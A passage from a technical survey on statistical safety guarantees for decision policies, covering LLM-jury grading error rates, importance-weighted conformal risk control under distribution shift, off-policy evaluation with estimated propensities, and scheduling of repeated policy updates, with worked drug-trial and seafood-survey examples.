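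Comparing the jury's grades with the benchmarks' own is more informative. The jury's false-pass rate, meaning how often it passed answers that the benchmarks counted as failures, was 5.3%, compared with 8.7% to 11.0% for individual judges. Using a more pessimistic score, the lowest of the three grades, reduced the rate to 3.9% but didn't eliminate false passes. Among the five subject areas, the jury's rate was highest for safety, at 6.7%.

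Errors were more common when the jury's members disagreed. The error rate was 18.7% on answers where their grades were more than 25 points apart, compared with 6.2% on the rest. But only 12.4% of answers had grades that far apart, so about 70% of the errors were on answers where the members roughly agreed.

Changes that shouldn't affect an answer's quality also affected its score. Paraphrasing a refusal moved one judge's score by more than 20 points in 19.6% of cases, and the jury's in 8.9%. A policy could therefore earn a higher floor through its style. (These figures come from the same experiment as the coverage rates that are hard to reconcile with the StepCOPS procedure, so they deserve some caution.)

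In a separate study of simulated robots, Shihab and colleagues computed scores from records of older policies and compared them with the truth by running each policy. The score's 10% quantile was no higher than the true 10% quantile in only 76.4% of 140 combinations of policy and task. With a score designed to be pessimistic, this rose to 93.6%.

Sometimes the records contain no information about the new policy. Suppose the old policy always took one action and the new policy always takes a different one, whose reward is −1 in one possible world and +1 in another. The records are identical in both worlds, so a floor that is valid in both can't be above −1, however many records there are. Raising it requires trying the new action or learning about its effects from another source.

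## When calibration data differ from deployment

All the guarantees so far require the calibration cases and the new cases to come from the same source, but often they don't. A hospital that wants to check a new treatment policy may have only records from the old one. Drug trials tend to enrol people healthier than later patients, and the mix of cases can change between calibration and use. A guarantee can still hold if the user knows how the two sources differ, or can at least bound the difference.

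### Weighting records from an old policy

Suppose a hospital chose between two drugs at random, giving drug A to 80% of patients and drug B to 20%. A new policy would give A to 40% and B to 60%. To estimate harm under the new policy $\pi$ from records of the old policy $\pi_0$, the hospital gives each record an *importance weight*,

$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)},$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $x$ the patient's characteristics. Each A record counts 0.5 times and each B record 3 times. Take 100 records, with harm between 0 and 1:

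| Harm | Drug A records | Drug B records | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 8 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The average harm is 13.4% without weights and 21.7% with them.

We can apply the same weights to order statistics. Suppose we know the 101 cases (100 records and the next patient) but not which one is the next patient. If the cases were exchangeable, each would be equally likely to be that patient. Here, case $i$ is the next patient with probability $w_i/\sum_j w_j$, because the new policy takes some actions more often than the old one did. The weighted quantile is therefore the lowest harm level such that the records at or below it have at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the total weight, where the total includes the next patient's weight.

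Suppose the tail share is 20% and the next patient gets drug B. The total weight is then 103, and 80% of it is 82.4. Records with harm of at most 0.2 have a combined weight of 75, and those with harm of at most 0.5 have a combined weight of 90, so the limit is 0.5. Without weighting, the limit would have been the 81st smallest harm, which is 0.2. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this weighted form of conformal prediction in 2019.

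Angelopoulos and colleagues extend conformal risk control in the same way to cases where only the mix of people changes, and people with the same characteristics still have the same distribution of outcomes. For a new person with characteristics $x$, the user picks the lowest caution level at which

$$\frac{\sum_i w(X_i)\,H_i(\lambda) + w(x)\,B}{\sum_i w(X_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha.$$

The average guarantee then holds exactly, even if the weights are unbounded. When outcomes change too, the user can multiply each harm by its weight and apply the ordinary rule, provided the weights are known and bounded. Weights of up to 3 raise the maximum harm from 1 to 3, so the smallest usable sample for a 5% budget rises from 19 cases to 59.

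Aldirawi and colleagues also cover non-monotone harm on a finite grid of settings. Weights of up to 3 triple a correction that depends on the range of harm, such as their $D$. With 10,000 cases and 100 settings, the correction grows from 1.8 to 5.4 percentage points. They leave open the case where the user has to estimate the weights.

### When the old policy has to be estimated

Doctors don't usually choose treatments with known probabilities. Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, fit a model $\hat p(a \mid x)$ of past decisions and, as in the method for treatment risk, let the user limit the error in its odds to a factor $\Gamma$. A record's weight must then lie between

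$$\underline{W} = \pi(a \mid x)\Big[1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\hat p(a \mid x)} - 1\Big)\Big] \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{W} = \pi(a \mid x)\Big[1 + \Gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\hat p(a \mid x)} - 1\Big)\Big].$$

The next case's weight is also unknown, so the method splits the records:

1. Use the first part to find a number $\bar w$ that the next case's weight exceeds with probability at most $\beta$. This is an order statistic of the upper weights $\overline{W}$, with the usual finite-sample correction.
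2. In the second part, give every loss at or below a candidate limit $\ell$ its lowest possible weight, and every loss above $\ell$ its highest.
3. Report the smallest $\ell$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{L_i \le \ell} \underline{W}_i}{\sum_{L_i \le \ell} \underline{W}_i + \sum_{L_i > \ell} \overline{W}_i + \bar w} \;\ge\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\beta}.$$

The probability that the next case's loss exceeds this limit should be at most $\gamma$, averaged over samples and new cases. The required share is slightly above $1-\gamma$ to allow for the chance that $\bar w$ is too low.

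In the drug example, suppose the 20% chance of getting drug B is only the hospital's estimate. With $\Gamma = 2$, the true chance could be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The B records then have weights between 1.8 and 5.4, and the A records between 0.45 and 0.6. Even if we assume the next weight is certain to be at most 5.4, the share at $\ell = 0.5$ is only 74%. The limit for a tail share of 20% is therefore 1, which is uninformative because 1 is the maximum harm.

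As stated in the published theorem, step 1 has a flaw. It computes $\bar w$ from the recorded actions, which the old policy chose, but the new policy will choose the next action. Suppose the old policy gave drug B to 3% of patients and the new one gives it to everybody. In a first part of 100 records, about 97 have a weight of 0, and with $\beta = 4.9\%$ the method can set $\bar w$ to 0. If the second part also has three B records, the "95%" limit is the largest of three losses, which covers the next loss with probability 75%. The user can correct this by drawing an action from the new policy for each person in the first part and computing $\overline{W}$ for that action. The paper also tries many values of $\beta$ and keeps the lowest limit, but choosing $\beta$ in advance is safer.

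The problem is less severe when the old policy took every action fairly often, as in the paper's experiments. In a simulation where hidden factors changed the odds by a factor of 2, the limits were too low at $\Gamma = 1$, valid at $\Gamma = 2$, and quite conservative at $\Gamma = 3$. Four times as much data didn't help at $\Gamma = 3$, because a larger sample doesn't reduce uncertainty about hidden factors.

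Ek and colleagues also used a US health survey of 1,107 people to compare high- and low-seafood diets, with blood mercury as the loss. On the high-seafood diet, women would average about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below the guideline of 8 for women of child-bearing age. But the method could certify only that about 80% of women would stay below 8 on this diet at $\Gamma = 1$, and about 50% at $\Gamma = 3$. For the low-seafood diet, the figure was about 95% throughout.

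### A high-probability version

In a contextual bandit problem, a policy sees a case, takes one action and receives one outcome. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, obtain a high-probability guarantee by randomly discarding records. The user keeps a record of weight $w$ with probability $w/w_{\max}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. The kept records are independent draws from the distribution the new policy would produce, so the exact binomial calculation applies to them without weights.

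This procedure shrinks the sample, because the user keeps on average only one record in $w_{\max}$. In the drug example, the user keeps every B record and one in six A records, or a third of the total. If harm is 0 or 1, 500 records leave about 167, of which at most 3 may be harmful for a budget of 5% at $\delta = 5\%$. The highest allowed rate of harm in the sample is therefore 1.8%, compared with 3.2% for 500 cases collected under the new policy. Each candidate policy has its own weights, so a user who compares several must repeat the procedure for each and correct for the number compared.

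If the user has to estimate the old policy, the guaranteed tail share rises from $\gamma$ to $\gamma + \Delta_w$, where $\Delta_w$ is the average absolute error of the weights. Wan and colleagues bound this error when the old policy is one of a finite list of models and the user picks the best-fitting one. The bound is very loose. With ten models, weights of up to 3, 1,000 records for fitting and a 5% chance of failure, it adds 62 percentage points to the tail share. Reducing this to 5 points would take about 150,000 records.

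In 1,000 simulations with 2,000 records each, the method mostly reached its target coverage of 80%. An earlier weighted method usually fell short because its model of the outcomes was wrong. Lowering $\delta$ to 1% made the prediction intervals only moderately longer.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) also bounds how far estimated weights can raise the risk above its target. The bounds depend on the error in the weights and on how much outcomes have changed for people with the same characteristics. In the paper's experiments, the failure rate stayed close to its target where methods that ignored the change failed. *Conformal Policy Control* avoids estimating the ratio by making a cap on it the setting that the user calibrates.

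### Actions nobody has tried

Weighting cannot correct for an action that the new policy takes but the old policy never took, because the ratio then has a zero in the denominator. The two-world example from Shihab and colleagues shows that no other method can correct for it either. For a policy that takes only untried actions, the only valid bound on expected harm is the maximum, $B$. This limit applies to all three guarantees.

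If a policy takes untried actions in only a share $q$ of cases, its expected harm could be as high as $qB$ plus the harm it does in the other cases. With $B = 1$ and a harm budget of 5%, the records can therefore support untried actions in at most 5% of cases, and that many only if the policy's other actions are harmless.

Actions that the old policy rarely took are nearly as hard to evaluate as those it never took. If it took an action in one case in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 records contain no example of it. For a new policy that always takes this action, the method of Wan and colleagues would need about 59,000 records to keep the 59 cases required for a 5% budget. A small experiment that tries the action would need far fewer cases.

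### From a trial to another population

Randomised trials remove hidden influences on treatment, but their participants can differ from the people a policy will serve. *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data* (Ek and Zachariah, 2023) extends the split-sample limit to this situation. The user needs the trial data and the characteristics of people in the target population, but not their outcomes. A model then estimates the odds that a person with given characteristics comes from the target population rather than the trial.

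Each trial participant's weight is the selection odds times the usual policy ratio. If people over 65 make up 20% of the trial and 50% of the target population, each of them counts 2.5 times and each younger participant 0.625 times, before the policy ratio is applied. The selection odds may be wrong by a factor of at most $\Gamma$, so the method multiplies the weights of losses above the limit by $\Gamma$ and divides the others by $\Gamma$.

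Even a moderate $\Gamma$ weakens the guarantee substantially. Suppose 10% of the weighted cases exceed some limit when the model is exactly right. In a large sample, the method can guarantee only that the tail share is at most 20% at $\Gamma = 1.5$, and at most 31% at $\Gamma = 2$.

Ek and Zachariah choose $\Gamma$ as they do for treatment risk, by leaving out recorded characteristics one at a time. In the seafood data, removing age, income or education changed the selection odds by a factor of at most about 2, so they recommend values between 1.5 and 2.

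In simulations with 500 trial participants for calibration, the method gave valid limits at $\Gamma = 2$, but at $\Gamma = 1$ the limits were too low for one of the target populations. The conventional logistic model also estimated the selection odds very badly for that population, while a more flexible model estimated them well.

The real-data example splits the seafood survey into an artificial trial of 461 people and a target group of 646, and uses a fitted model to simulate the trial's diets and mercury levels. For $\Gamma$ up to 2, the method certifies with 90% probability that the mercury level of a person in the target group on the low-seafood diet would stay below 8 micrograms. The example illustrates the method but doesn't test it against a real trial.

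The method computes the limit on the next weight from trial participants, so it shares the flaw in step 1. The same fix works if the user draws both people from the target sample and actions from the new policy. The target population must also overlap with the trial population. For example, if the trial excluded people with kidney disease, its data can't bound the policy's harm to them without further assumptions. Since the method bounds the loss itself, it doesn't limit counterfactual harm.

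### Cases that change over time

A user who knows nothing about the form of a change can still limit the damage if the change is small. The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If 2% of June's cases are of a kind that never occurred in January, and the rest are as before, the distance is 2%. For ordinary conformal risk control with independent cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the bound

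$$\mathbb{E}\big[H_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha + B\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{TV}(Z_i, Z_{n+1}),$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th case. The sum makes this bound very loose. With 500 calibration cases, a distance of only 0.01% for each adds 5 percentage points, and the January example adds 1,000.

If the calibration cases all come from one source, a simpler argument gives a much better bound. The calibration sample fixes the caution level before the next case arrives. At any fixed level, moving from the old source to the new one can raise expected harm by at most $B$ times the total variation distance between them. For any sample size, the average guarantee therefore weakens from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + B \cdot \mathrm{TV}$, which is 7% in the January example. The high-probability guarantee weakens by the same amount, with the same $\delta$.

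The user still has to know the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, and the calibration sample contains no information about it. Unlabelled cases from June can show that people's characteristics have changed, but not that the same action has become more harmful.

When change follows a pattern, past data can say something about the future. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, assume that each policy's performance over time follows a smooth trend, which a fixed set of known curves can describe. Their algorithm, SPIN, decides whether to replace a safe policy:

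1. Use one part of the records to find a candidate policy.
2. On the other part, use importance weights to estimate how well the candidate and the safe policy would each have done in every past period.
3. Fit a trend to each series of estimates and extend it to a future period.
4. Measure the uncertainty with the *wild bootstrap*, which flips the signs of the fitting errors at random, rebuilds the series and repeats the forecast many times.
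5. Replace the safe policy only if the candidate's lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound.

The bounds reach their stated coverage only as the number of past periods grows. The drift also must not depend on the policy's actions or include sudden jumps.

Chandak and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated system that recommends products to a user whose interests vary with the seasons. They compared it with a similar safety test that assumes no change, with a failure probability of 5%:

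| Speed of change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than the safe policy, test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Worse than the safe policy, SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Improvement, test that assumes no change | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Improvement, SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The test that assumes no change failed most often when change was slow. Fast change makes the estimates noisier, which widens the bounds, so the test keeps the safe policy more often. SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded 5% when change was faster, which is unsurprising because its guarantee is only asymptotic. SPIN also reuses test data from one update to the next.

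### Replacing a policy again and again

Even if the source of cases never changes, each new policy may be worse than the one it replaces. The correction to high-confidence policy improvement showed that $k$ rounds, each with failure probability $\delta$, can have a total failure probability as high as $k\delta$. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, plan the whole series of updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows makers of AI medical devices to submit plans for future changes.

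An update is unsafe if the new policy performs worse on average than the one it replaces. The user sets a budget $\varepsilon$ for the *expected number* of unsafe updates. This number is the sum of each update's probability of being unsafe, even if the updates depend on each other. For example, twelve monthly updates with a 10% chance each give an expected 1.2 unsafe updates, while four quarterly updates with a 3% chance each give 0.12. The probability of at least one unsafe update is never more than the expected number.

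The method uses past training runs to estimate how well a policy trained on a given amount of data performs, and how often a later policy is worse than an earlier one. It then searches all possible schedules for the one with the highest average performance within the budget. The method compares each new policy only with its predecessor, so it doesn't keep expected harm below a fixed limit. It also counts a slightly worse policy the same as a disastrous one.

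Stricter budgets turn out to be fairly cheap. If performance improves at an average rate $\mu$ with random variation $\sigma$ (a model based on Brownian motion), the best waiting time between updates over $T$ periods is approximately

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\,\log\frac{T}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 60 periods, cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the wait by about 36%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial. In the simulation with the clearest improvements and a budget of 0.01, their schedule achieved 82% of the gain from updating every period, compared with 53% for updates at regular intervals. The schedule was at least as good as every alternative at every budget, as expected, because the comparison used the same estimates that the method had used to choose it.

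Those estimates can be wrong, so the basic method doesn't guarantee that the true risk is within budget. A finite-sample version replaces each estimated risk with an upper bound that holds for all possible updates at once. With 60 possible update times, 400 independent training runs and a 5% failure probability, even an update that was never unsafe has an upper bound of 0.11, so a budget of 0.1 would allow no updates. The runs must also be independent, and resamples of a single dataset, like those from the stroke trial, are not independent.

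*Anytime-valid* methods also allow repeated recalibration. The method in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) keeps an entire sequence of thresholds within the risk limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the user can recalibrate after every new case without dividing $\delta$. It also covers a change of source with known weights, but with a much wider margin. With a 5% budget and the weights from the drug example, the stand-in for the variance is about 42 times as large as without a change, so the margin is roughly six times as wide.

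A policy that learns from the data it collects is updated repeatedly while the source of its data changes. For such policies, *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) replaces the average guarantee of Conformal Policy Control with a high-probability guarantee that holds only asymptotically.

### Which guarantees have an extension

The table lists the assumptions each guarantee needs besides independent cases. Every guarantee except the one for an unknown change also requires overlap between the calibration data and the deployment data.

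| Situation | Average guarantee | High-probability guarantee | Asymptotic guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from a known old policy | Known weights | Known weights with an upper limit | Known weights with finite variance |
| Records from an estimated old policy | Odds wrong by at most $\Gamma$ | A limit on the average error of the weights | Error of the weights shrinks to zero |
| Another population | Known weights, or selection odds wrong by at most $\Gamma$ | Known weights with an upper limit | Error of the weights shrinks to zero, and outcomes unchanged for similar people |
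| Unknown change | A limit on the total variation distance | The same | The same |
| Drift along a trend | A limit on the total variation distance | The same | Smooth trend of a known form |
| Repeated updates | Risks of the updates add up | Divide $\delta$, or use an anytime-valid method | Divide $\delta$ |

A user can't confirm most of these assumptions from the data at hand, except for known weights, but may not need them if they can collect even a few labelled cases from the new source. If the policy is fixed and harm is 0 or 1, 59 new cases with no harm are enough to certify a 5% budget at $\delta = 5\%$, without weights or $\Gamma$.
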